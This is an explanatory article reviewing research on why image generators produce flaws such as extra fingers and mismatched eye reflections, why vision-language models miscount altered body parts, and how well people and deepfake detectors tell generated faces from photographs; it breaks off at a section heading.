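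In 2024 Adejumoke Owolabi, a master's student at the University of Hull, and the astrophysicist Kevin Pimbblet applied the Gini index, which astronomers use on galaxies, to images of real and generated faces. The index measures how evenly light is spread over an image, from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for all the light in a single pixel. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Want to spot a deepfake?*, it revealed differences between the eyes of generated faces, while a second set of galaxy measures did not work well. Nautilus' *The Galaxies in Your Eyes* reports that they made the fake images themselves and took the real ones from a public collection.

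Pimbblet acknowledged that the method produces false positives and false negatives, and the society's account gives no accuracy figure. The index doesn't measure the position of the light, so a window reflected on the left of one eye and the right of the other could score as a perfect match. The study suggests that mismatched reflections still occurred in 2024, but it can't show how common they were.

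### Quirks of design and failures of consistency

The design of the networks caused the water-drop marks, the checkerboard patterns and the texture that stuck to the pixel grid, and it would cause the same errors in pictures of cars or churches. Engineers removed the water-drop marks and the sticking without giving the networks any new information about faces.

Mismatched eyes and earrings are better evidence of what the network learned, because each eye or earring can look convincing even when the pair doesn't match. To draw the same window reflected in both eyes, a generator needs some internal information about their shared lighting. If it draws two plausible but unrelated reflections, it either lacks that information or doesn't use it for the eyes.

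Training may also have done little to reward the generator for matching the reflections in the two eyes. If each reflection covers 30 pixels, the two together take up about 0.006% of a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. If the discriminator ignores so small a detail, the generator gains nothing from a match, as in the one-ear example. Training the same generator with an additional discriminator that receives only an enlarged view of the two eyes would test this. If the reflections then matched, the original failure would have been due to weak training pressure, and the network's design would have been adequate.

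StyleGAN2 largely eliminated mismatched eye colours without being given a rule that eyes should match, using the same basic contest between generator and discriminator as earlier GANs. An iris is much larger than a reflection, so a discriminator can detect mismatched colours more easily than mismatched reflections. GANs could evidently learn some relations between distant parts of a face, and learned the conspicuous ones first, which suggests that pressure from the discriminator matters.

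Ragged pupils don't clearly belong to either group. The error is local, so avoiding it doesn't require the network to connect distant parts of the face, but no one has traced it to a particular layer or operation as Karras and colleagues did with the water-drop marks. *Eyes Tell All* attributes it to the lack of anatomical constraints in training. A shortage of fine detail may also contribute. Karras, Laine and colleagues found that an early version of StyleGAN2 produced what were essentially sharpened 512 × 512-pixel images instead of true 1,024 × 1,024 ones, and they enlarged the network to correct this.

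Diffusion models have also had problems with eyes and with consistency, as GANs did. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide that covers diffusion models, lists misaligned and non-circular pupils. But it also shows a generated eye with no obvious flaw, and a real photograph of Joe Biden in which low resolution makes his eyes look hollow. *Detecting Multimedia Generated by Large AI Models* (2024) notes that DALL·E 2, an early diffusion model from OpenAI, sometimes drew parallel lines that did not converge on a common vanishing point, although each line could look right by itself, as with mismatched reflections.

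## Extra fingers: generators that draw them and models that fail to count them

Drawing hands is the best-known failure of diffusion models. Each finger of a six-fingered hand may look convincing by itself even though the hand as a whole is wrong, just as each earring in an unmatched pair can look right.

Image generators may draw extra fingers because hands have many joints, take many poses and are small in most photographs, where cups or pockets often hide some of the fingers. Captions may also contribute. People rarely mention the number of fingers when they caption a picture, so a model that learns from captioned pictures rarely gets the number from the text.

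In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues tested some of these explanations by training a diffusion model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands. The photographs came from a collection showing 190 people opening and closing their fingers against a white background. The model still generated sharp pictures of hands with too many or too few fingers, sometimes as many as eight. Of the generated hands the researchers labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had some other number.

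| Explanation | Did the experiment test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hands are small in the picture | Yes, with close-ups | Errors remained |
| Objects hide the fingers | Yes, with unobstructed hands | Errors remained |
| Hands take many poses | Only partly, because the fingers still moved | Errors remained with fewer poses |
| Captions omit the number | No, because the model learned from pictures alone | Errors can occur without captions, but better captions might still reduce them |

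The error can therefore occur without small or hidden hands. The experiment did not compare clear hands with obscured ones, so small or hidden hands may still make the error more common in ordinary generators.

### Samples between two possibilities

Aithal and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, and a diffusion model sometimes generates a sample that falls between two clusters, where there were no training examples.

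The simplest case replaces the picture with a single number that is always +1 or −1, each half the time. The program adds noise of typical size σ, and the network receives the noisy value x. Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the original number, because subtracting one from x gives the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the original was +1 rather than −1 are e^(2x/σ²), so the best estimate of the original is

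(e^(2x/σ²) − 1) / (e^(2x/σ²) + 1) = tanh(x/σ²).

This function is close to −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with a slope of 1/σ² at zero. When σ is 0.1, the slope is 100, and the estimate goes from −0.96 to +0.96 as x moves from −0.02 to +0.02. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions than this. The table compares the ideal estimate at σ = 0.1 with that of a network that has learned tanh(5x), whose slope at zero is 5.

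| Noisy value x | Ideal estimate | Smoother network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training does little to correct the smoother network. At this noise level, a training example falls between −0.5 and +0.5 only if the noise is more than five times its typical size, which happens about once in 3.5 million examples. Outside that range, the two estimates are almost equal.

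The generator can reach the gap more easily because it removes noise in steps. Suppose it is at x = 0.05 when σ is 0.5. About 1% of samples are that close to zero at this stage. The ideal estimate is tanh(0.2), about 0.20. If the next step reduces σ to 0.1, it removes 80% of the noise and so moves x 80% of the way to the estimate, to about 0.17. In the last step, the ideal denoiser would move the sample to 1.00, but the smoother network leaves it at 0.69, a value that never occurs in the data.

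Aithal and colleagues found this behaviour in a similar experiment with narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. They trained a model on 50,000 values and generated 100 million, some of which fell in the empty gaps between clusters. Fewer did so when they used more training data, took more steps or moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. None did when they replaced the network's estimate with the exact formula, which is strong evidence that the smoothness of the learned function caused the error in this simple case. In a second experiment, with 25 clusters on a square grid, the stray samples fell only between nearest neighbours.

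### From numbers to fingers

Averaging two photographs of hands pixel by pixel produces a faint double exposure, not a sharp sixth finger. Mode interpolation can therefore explain extra fingers only if the blending happens in the network's representation.

An experiment with simple shapes supports this. Each training picture had three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no shape appeared twice. About 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape. When the researchers mapped the network's internal activity, pictures with squares at both the top and the bottom lay between those with a single square at the top and those with a single square at the bottom. A finger that could be in either of two places might likewise end up in both. However, Aithal and colleagues did not publish a similar map for hands, and they describe the link to extra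 fingers as a hypothesis.

Their other evidence from hands is indirect. At every step, the network estimates what the finished picture will be. This estimate keeps changing late in the process for samples that end up between clusters, while for others it settles. Discarding the hands whose estimates changed most removed 80% of those with the wrong number of fingers and kept 81% of the rest. Among the labelled pictures, this would cut the share of wrong hands from 31% to about 10%.

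Later work gives reason to doubt that coarse steps are the main cause of hands with the wrong number of fingers. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 5,050 photographs that each showed a hand with five fingers. Increasing the number of sampling steps from 25 to 100 often failed to reduce finger errors, although it helped with simple shapes and with rendered mugs, apples and clocks. The network's estimate may be wrong in a way that smaller steps can't correct.

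Fu and colleagues also found that the rate of miscounting correlated only weakly with FID, the quality score that StyleGAN's designers used. FID reflected severely deformed hands much better.

*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also links these errors to the smoothness of the learned function and proposes adjusting that smoothness during generation. Removing it entirely would be a mistake, because a denoiser that fitted a finite set of training pictures exactly would only reproduce those pictures. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, argues that smoothing lets a model produce new pictures between the ones it learned from. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) likewise notes that some interpolations are useful. Interpolating between two training faces can produce a good face,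 but interpolating between two positions of the same finger produces a faulty hand if the result includes both.

### Drawing each part separately

A network may also miscount because it draws each part of a picture without taking enough account of the others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, studied this in pictures of text, where diffusion models often draw correct letters in a meaningless order.

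In one test, each training picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule, so a model that chose digits at random would succeed about 7% of the time. A U-Net trained on 470 of the valid combinations obeyed the rule in 20.6% of its pictures, and a transformer trained on the same 470 did so in about 90%. But almost all the correct pictures repeated combinations from the training set. Less than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a new valid combination, so the transformer had apparently memorised the examples without learning to add.

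To find out what the networks were using, Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the output for one digit depended on each part of the noisy input. Their local dependency ratio is

(squared sensitivity to the digit's own area) / (squared sensitivity to the whole picture).

A ratio of 1 means that the rest of the picture has no influence. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio started high and fell as the network began to reproduce the training combinations. Both networks could have used the whole picture from the start, so their designs did not force them to work locally.

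The researchers' theory explains why training can favour this. Suppose three signs, each + or −, must multiply to +. Knowing one sign doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing two determines the third. Lu and colleagues proved that, for rules of this kind, if a simple two-layer network treats each sign separately, training keeps it doing so. They also proved that training from small starting weights moves the network close to that state. The network then draws each sign at random, so it breaks the rule half the time.

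Fingers don't meet the conditions of this proof, because you can tell a good deal about a finger's neighbours from its position. But a toy example shows how local drawing would produce hands with the wrong number of fingers. Suppose there are six places where a finger could go, and real hands fill five of them. A network that fills each place independently with probability 5/6 gets the average number right, but draws exactly five fingers only (5/6)⁵ = 40% of the time. It draws six 33% of the time and four or fewer 26% of the time.

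The best evidence that locality affects body parts comes from generated images of clothing. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives a formula for what a convolutional model will draw if it can use only small patches of the picture. The formula's output closely matches what trained networks produce from the same starting noise, including clothes with the wrong number of sleeves or legs. Late in generation, these networks used patches less than about five pixels wide. A network limited to such a patch can continue a sleeve without information about how many sleeves there already are.

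This account and mode interpolation can both be true, since a network that ignores distant parts of the picture may also blend two possible positions. An experimenter could test the role of locality in hands by changing one finger in a half-finished picture and measuring how much the network's estimate of the other fingers changes.

### Which errors people notice

Wrong fingers are only one sign of a generated image. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports a public online experiment in which 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers about whether images were real. The main set contained 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After the researchers excluded images that more than 90% of answers got right,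 participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones.

Kamali and colleagues sorted artefacts into five classes. They looked for these in the 218 generated images that participants identified correctly less than 80% of the time, and used GPT-3.5 to classify the reasons participants gave in their comments.

| Class | Example | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
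|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra or missing fingers, a very long neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

Functional errors were the most common in these images, but participants mentioned anatomy about three times as often as function. The comparison is loose because the comments also cover easier images, but it suggests that errors in hands are well known partly because people look at hands and know what to expect. A badly attached guitar string may be an equally serious failure of consistency, but many viewers wouldn't notice it. Unlimited viewing time raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for images with functional errors and by 11 points for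 images with anatomical errors.

The study doesn't show how often the generators made mistakes. The researchers chose the 450 images from more than 3,000 and left out those that looked generated at first glance. When they later generated 482 new images from some of the same prompts without selecting the best, the original images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

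### How common anatomical errors are in 2026

Newer studies suggest that people and hands are still harder to draw than most other things. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants inspected 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in 136 images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of people and hands. If the study used equal numbers of all four subjects, these are success rates of 45% and 6%. But participants could also report an image for looking like computer graphics, so the other 94% of the images of people and hands may not all have had bad anatomy.

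*ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of faulty images, and hand errors are the most common label in each. In *MagicMirror* (2025), 30% of about 343,000 generated images have an anatomical error. These findings don't give error rates for current models, because the collections include images from older generators and the people who compiled the collections may have looked for faults.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, offer a more standardised test. It has 500 prompts, including hand gestures and people holding objects, and Gemini-3-Pro judges whether each picture contains an anatomical error. The judge agrees with people in 82% of cases, which is too low for measuring a good generator. If it is wrong 18% of the time on both correct and faulty pictures, a generator with a true error rate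 of 5% would appear to have a rate of

0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.18 ≈ 21%.

The test can still rank generators that differ a lot. Li and colleagues used it on FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, both from 2024 or earlier, so their results do not show how often the best models of 2026 fail.

Their main contribution is a training method. They took pictures with plausible anatomy, damaged one part of each and trained the generators to prefer the undamaged version. Training on more than 10,000 such pairs consistently reduced anatomical errors without changing the networks' design. As with reflections in the eyes, part of the problem may therefore have been that ordinary training put too little weight on a small area.

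*Mage-Flow* (2026), which introduces an image generator, includes a scoring rubric that requires exactly five distinct fingers on every visible hand. Taken literally, this rule would mark down a correct picture of a hand holding a cup with some fingers hidden.

### Models that give the usual number

Automatic judges can also fail because vision-language models often miss an extra body part. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 animals and add one leg to each, which produced 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the pictures by hand and asked five models how many legs each animal had.

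All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2.1%, and about 94% of their answers were the usual number. People did not find the pictures hard, as the table shows. The developers of Moondream-2B and Molmo-72B trained these models to point at objects.

| Who counted | Accuracy on altered animals |
|---|---|
| People, after 2 seconds | 93.8% |
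| People, after 0.2 seconds | 50.0% |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4% |
| Molmo-72B | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% |
| o3 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% |

Vo and colleagues attribute these answers to prior knowledge overriding the image. If only one dog in 10,000 has five legs, and the model's reading of a picture favours five over four by 100 to 1, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the dog has four. This way of answering is sensible on ordinary photographs, but it fails on the altered set because every animal there has an extra leg, which is a large distribution shift. The human results fit the same explanation. People who saw the picture for only 0.2 seconds gave the usual number 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who saw it for two seconds.

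Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, board games and other familiar patterns, and the models' average accuracy over all seven tasks was 17%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered it to 13%, while removing the background raised it to 38%. Both results fit the explanation that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

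In the most direct test, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal activity of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The probe was right 95% of the time using the vision encoder's output and 89% using the language model's last layer. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Information about the number of legs seems to have reached the last layer without affecting the answer, much as the image classifiers trained on misleading backgrounds kept useful information that their final layer ignored.

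The five-legged pictures were edited, but the four-legged ones seem not to have been, so the probe may have learned a shortcut, detecting traces of editing instead of counting legs. Using an editor to redraw an existing leg in the four-legged pictures would rule this out.

Prior knowledge also can't explain all the errors. LLaVA-OneVision-S was right only 66% of the time when it had to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, although rectangles have no usual number that could mislead it. Counting step by step can help. Molmo-72B gave the right answer for about 90% of the altered animals when it pointed at the legs, but it often answered without pointing.

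### Newer models and six-fingered hands

Newer models count ordinary objects well. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), two Gemini models scored close to the maximum on photographs with few objects. A tool for marking objects while counting raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on these photographs from 66% to 79%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on pictures of dots by 30 points. Newer models may still have the bias despite good results on ordinary photographs, because the models that failed on five-legged animals had also counted the legs of normal animals perfectly. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, are now more than a year old.

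Models have the same trouble with six-fingered hands. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs pictures of normal hands with altered ones. In one failed example, the model starts its written reasoning from the rule that each hand should have five fingers, then repeatedly mentions six without settling on an answer. It does not use this evidence of the extra finger to reach the right answer.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) followed the internal activity of a model that answered "five" for a six-fingered hand. The model's representation of a hand directly activated its representation of the number five. The researchers found no features for six in this case, although they had found features elsewhere in the model that respond to groups of three objects. They also found activity related to the number two, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

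This is good evidence that the model recalled the number instead of counting, but the researchers leave open whether its vision encoder failed to represent the sixth finger clearly or later layers failed to use that representation. Only the first would be a shallow representation of the image. A linear probe like the one for animal legs could help distinguish these explanations if it were trained on five- and six-fingered hands that had all gone through the same editing.

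## Whether people and software can still tell generated faces from photographs

By 2022 most people could no longer tell the best GAN faces from photographs, at least when researchers had first removed the pictures with obvious flaws. Most experiments since then have also discarded flawed faces first, which limits what they can show about the generators.

### Faces that looked more real than real ones

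In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to tell photographs from faces generated by StyleGAN2. Scientific American reported that participants were right 48.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A second group, which received a short lesson on typical flaws and got feedback after every answer, scored about 59%. A third group rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale).

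White generated faces were the hardest to classify. Miller, Steward and colleagues (*AI Hyperrealism*, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that people had called 69.5% of the White generated faces human, but only 52.2% of the photographs of White people. For faces of other races the figures were almost equal, at 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for photographs.

They then showed the White faces to 124 White adults in the United States, who called 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones human. The difference was 0.64 times the typical spread of the scores, a measure called Cohen's d. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

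These participants were right only 43% of the time overall. Random guessing would average 50%, so they had noticed a real difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted it.

To find out what had misled the first group, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the faces, without telling them that some were generated. Each person rated one of 14 qualities. These raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The first group had treated good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, although both were more common in the generated faces.

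Miller and colleagues attribute the racial difference to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. Their explanation is plausible because the generator had more examples from which to learn how White faces vary. Removing flawed pictures can't easily explain the difference, since the same criteria applied to every group. But nobody has yet confirmed the cause by training the same generator on equal numbers of faces from each group and repeating the test.

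### Newer generators and better judges

Some later experiments used newer generators. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), people were right 41% of the time overall and identified only 20% of the synthetic images, which were made with ChatGPT.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on faces from StyleGAN3. Of these, 283 were super-recognisers, people who score far above average on face recognition tests. The researchers excluded hats, glasses and hands but left visible errors in the generated faces. In one test, participants saw a photograph and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one. Without training, ordinary participants picked correctly 42% of the time and super-recognisers 54%, which was not reliably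 better than guessing.

*Too good to be true* (2026), a study by James Dunn and colleagues at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University, tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers on 200 pictures of White faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. The researchers had removed obvious flaws beforehand (Gilbert, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026). Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7% (Dolan, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, 2026).

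Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised their accuracy, but pooling the volunteers' answers did not. Pooling helps little when each person is barely better than chance. If nine people judge independently, the majority is right about 67% of the time when each person is right 57.3% of the time, but only 52% of the time when each is right 50.7% of the time. In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit further.

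Faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, have been easier to identify. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 20 photographs and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65.5% of the time. They judged 74% of the photographs and 43% of the Firefly faces to be real, so the generated faces did not seem more real than the photographs. Participants had seen a few labelled examples first, which may have helped.

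*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, a July 2026 paper in the Journal of Vision by Alexis McGuire and colleagues, reports that people told generated faces from photographs with 58.4% accuracy. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people each judged 96 faces, and the figure covers photographs, StyleGAN2 faces and Firefly faces together. People probably did better than 58.4% on the Firefly faces, the only ones made by a diffusion model, because these looked less realistic than the GAN faces. Yet a separate group rated the Firefly faces the most trustworthy, at 4.70, compared with 4.36 for the GAN faces and 4.03 for the photographs.

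The table gives results for people without a full training session. The effect sizes compare different things, so a larger number doesn't mean an easier test.

| Study | Generator | People | Flawed faces removed? | Accuracy | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 | Yes | 48.2% | 0.75 (White generated faces called human more often than White real ones) |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 124 | Yes | 43% | 0.64 (same comparison) |
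| Gray and colleagues, side-by-side test | StyleGAN3 | 188 | No | 42%; super-recognisers 54% | 0.67 (super-recognisers against others) |
| *Too good to be true* | StyleGAN2 | 125 | Yes | 50.7%; super-recognisers 57.3% | 0.55 (same comparison) |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly | 172 | Yes | 65.5% | 1.35 (accuracy against guessing) |
| *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* | StyleGAN2 and Firefly | 169 | Yes | 58.4% | – |

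These results provide little evidence about the best generators of late 2026. StyleGAN3 dates from 2021, and the Firefly faces are probably from 2024 or earlier, since the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024) described McGuire's experiment as already under way. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at ANU who worked on the super-recogniser study, told Gilbert that images from popular tools such as ChatGPT don't reflect how realistic the most advanced face generators have become. But the 20% detection rate for ChatGPT's faces suggests that popular tools can be just as convincing.

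### Teaching people what to look for

Gray and colleagues also tested a five-minute lesson. Participants saw six generated faces with errors pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on ten faces with feedback. In a test that showed one face at a time, ordinary participants identified 51% of the generated faces if they had taken the lesson and 31% if they had not. Super-recognisers identified 64% with the lesson and 41% without it.

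Part of this gain came from a greater willingness to call any face fake. Gray and colleagues separated this from skill with a sensitivity score, which is zero for guessing and negative for people who call real faces fake more often than generated ones. Ordinary participants scored −0.49 without the lesson and −0.07 with it, so the lesson brought them only to about the level of guessing. Super-recognisers scored 0.02 without it and 0.74 with it. The gains were about 0.8 standard deviations for ordinary participants and 1.2 for super-recognisers. They were less than half as large in the side-by-side test, where a general suspicion of faces doesn't affect the score.

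The lesson's effect may not last. According to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, Meike Ramon, a face-processing expert who reviewed the study, pointed out that the researchers didn't retest anyone later. Different people took the tests with and without the lesson, so the study can't show how much any one person improved. Gray advised people to slow down and inspect the features, but slower participants were more accurate in only two of the study's ten groups.

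Teaching people to spot errors doesn't help when a generated face has none. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) instead directed people's attention to six qualities of the whole face, without explaining how to use them: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants improved on new faces, and their mean accuracy nearly doubled. A control group that took the test twice without training showed that practice alone did not explain the gain. The effect was probably so large because participants already noticed useful differences and had to learn whether each one indicated a generated face or a real one.

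Researchers at the University of Victoria repeated the training online, and accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour, according to MacLaurin in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. Both teams used StyleGAN faces, and Dawel said in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that the researchers still had to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

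The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a similar course of 15 to 20 minutes, tested on more than 600 people. It teaches that a familiar, well-proportioned face in a very polished picture is more likely to be generated, and a memorable one more likely to be real. Participants' accuracy rose from below chance to above it, and the training still worked in a surprise test 20 days later. They identified more generated faces and mistook fewer real faces for generated ones, so they had not merely become more suspicious. The course first appeared in a 2024 preprint, and Gray and colleagues describe its effect as large.

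The course also teaches people to ignore smooth skin, which is poor advice for some generators. In Ivory and colleagues' test with Firefly faces, smooth skin was the only one of eight cues whose use was associated with higher accuracy. Someone who has learned to spot one generator's faces may therefore do worse on another's, and software detectors have the same problem.

### Faces that are too average

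The clues in early GAN faces were usually in one place, such as an ear or a tooth. Newer training courses teach people to look for signs that don't depend on any single feature being wrong. Generated faces are unusually typical as a group, though any one of them could belong to a real person.

Psychologists use the term face-space for an imaginary map on which similar faces lie close together and the average face is at the centre. Dunn and colleagues used face-recognition networks to build such a map and found that generated faces were closer to the centre than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face generated if it was near the centre. The other volunteers relied heavily on age, often wrongly assuming that an older-looking face was real.

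Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured the shapes of 1,200 faces. A program marked 478 points on each face, and they calculated how far the points were from their average positions on real faces of the same race and gender. The mean distance was 0.053 for photographs, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for Firefly faces.

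The difference between photographs and StyleGAN2 faces is real but small, at about half a standard deviation. If the distances follow bell curves, a judge using this measure alone would be right about 60% of the time. An extra finger is much stronger evidence that a single picture was generated, because very few people have one.

Averageness also didn't explain people's mistakes. Ivory and Nightingale divided the faces into 24 groups by source, race and gender, and accuracy didn't change reliably with averageness in any of them. The measure covers only the shape of the face, so people may have been responding to skin, hair or lighting. It also doesn't always match how distinctive people find a face. Participants in Ivory and colleagues' experiment rated Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than photographs, although Firefly faces are more average in shape. In *Recognition of real and artificial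 intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants remembered generated faces better than real ones, whereas Miller's raters had found generated faces less memorable.

### Does the generator miss unusual faces?

A generator that had fully learned the range of human faces would produce unusual ones as often as they occur in its training photographs. The StyleGAN2 comparison tests this well because the real faces came from the collection used to train the generator. The generated faces' smaller spread suggests that the generator produces too few faces far from the average.

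There are two other explanations, however, and neither depends on what the network learned. One is a setting called truncation. StyleGAN represents each face as a list of numbers, w, and the user can move this list towards the average list, m, before the network draws the picture:

new w = m + ψ(w − m).

Setting the truncation value ψ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0.7 moves every list of numbers 30% closer to the average, which usually gives cleaner but less varied pictures. The network may be able to draw more unusual faces than people ask it for. Ivory and Nightingale suggest truncation as a reason GAN faces look average, but they did not test this by varying ψ.

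The other explanation is that the researchers removed flawed pictures. Ivory and Nightingale note that a GAN tends to make more errors on faces far from its average. Suppose a generator produces 50 typical and 50 unusual faces, and 10% of the typical ones and 60% of the unusual ones have a visible flaw. The researchers would keep 45 typical and 20 unusual faces, so 69% of the selected set would be typical.

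In this example the generator does produce unusual people, but produces them badly. That would still be a weakness in what it learned, though a different one from leaving them out. Miller and colleagues defend the screening because fraudsters also pick out good pictures. This justifies screening when measuring the risk of deception, but not when measuring the generator's range. Measuring a large, unselected sample at ψ = 1 would distinguish between these explanations.

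Firefly doesn't use truncation, yet its faces were almost as average as StyleGAN2's. This may be partly because Adobe trained it on stock and openly licensed images, and people who pose for stock photographs may look more conventional than people in snapshots. Many diffusion models also have a guidance setting that makes a picture fit its description more closely and, like truncation, reduces variety.

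### Detectors that fail on a new generator

Software can use the same qualities far better than people do. Miller and colleagues gave a standard classifier the average ratings for their 200 faces, and it sorted 188 of them (94%) correctly. Computer models using the cues from the Southampton course also reached 94%. But Miller's classifier was trained on StyleGAN2 faces and tested on others from the same generator. It could have learned that distinctive faces are usually real. That rule would tend to mislabel Firefly faces as real, because people rated them as more distinctive than photographs.

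Most detectors examine the picture itself for visible errors, differences in symmetry or traces in the frequency spectrum, as *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* explains. One detector, described in *Deepfake face detection using hybrid bag-of-visual-words and multi-CNN feature fusion* (2026), scored 99.12% on a large set of photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. It identified 99.0% of the generated faces and 99.2% of the real ones.

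That result doesn't show how well the detector would work on faces from a generator missing from its training data. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) explains why detectors often fail on such generators. A detector trained on one generator learns to recognise that generator's traces and classifies everything without them as real, including pictures from other generators. If a new generator left none of the traces that the 99.12% detector relies on, the detector would flag only about 0.8% of the generated faces, the same rate at which it wrongly flags photographs. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on a test with equal numbers of generated faces and photographs.

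A detector that fails on faces from a new model shows brittle generalisation in the strict sense, because it fails only because those faces lack the cue it learned. Ojha and colleagues reduced the problem by using features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures and not on detecting fakes. This raised accuracy on generators absent from the detector's training by about 26 percentage points over the best earlier method.

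### Detectors that learn the file format

A detector can also score well without relying on any trace left by the generator. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a widely used collection for training and testing detectors. Its photographs were JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated pictures were uncompressed and came in a few fixed sizes. JPEG compression leaves faint marks, so a detector could do well by labelling every picture without them as generated.

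A detector that labels every JPEG real and every other file generated would score 100% on a collection where every photograph is a JPEG and no generated picture is. If a website then converted every upload to JPEG, the detector would label every picture real, including the generated ones.

Grommelt and colleagues showed that existing detectors had learned partly from differences in compression and size between real and generated images. When the researchers removed these differences from the training data, the accuracy of two standard networks on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

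Pictures from the internet combine these problems, since they come from many generators, and websites have often compressed or resized them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected real and fake material that had circulated on social media or that users had sent to a detection service during 2024. The AUC of openly available image detectors was 45% lower on this material than on earlier benchmarks. That drop would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors and open ones further trained on the new material did better, but none matched the accuracy of professional forensic analysts.

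## Whether a correct image shows that a network has learned the object's structure

A detector can score well by learning file formats, and a generator might similarly draw a flawless face without encoding that the face's two halves belong together. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a very small scale with two networks that produce identical-looking images of a skull in very different ways.

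### Two networks that draw one skull

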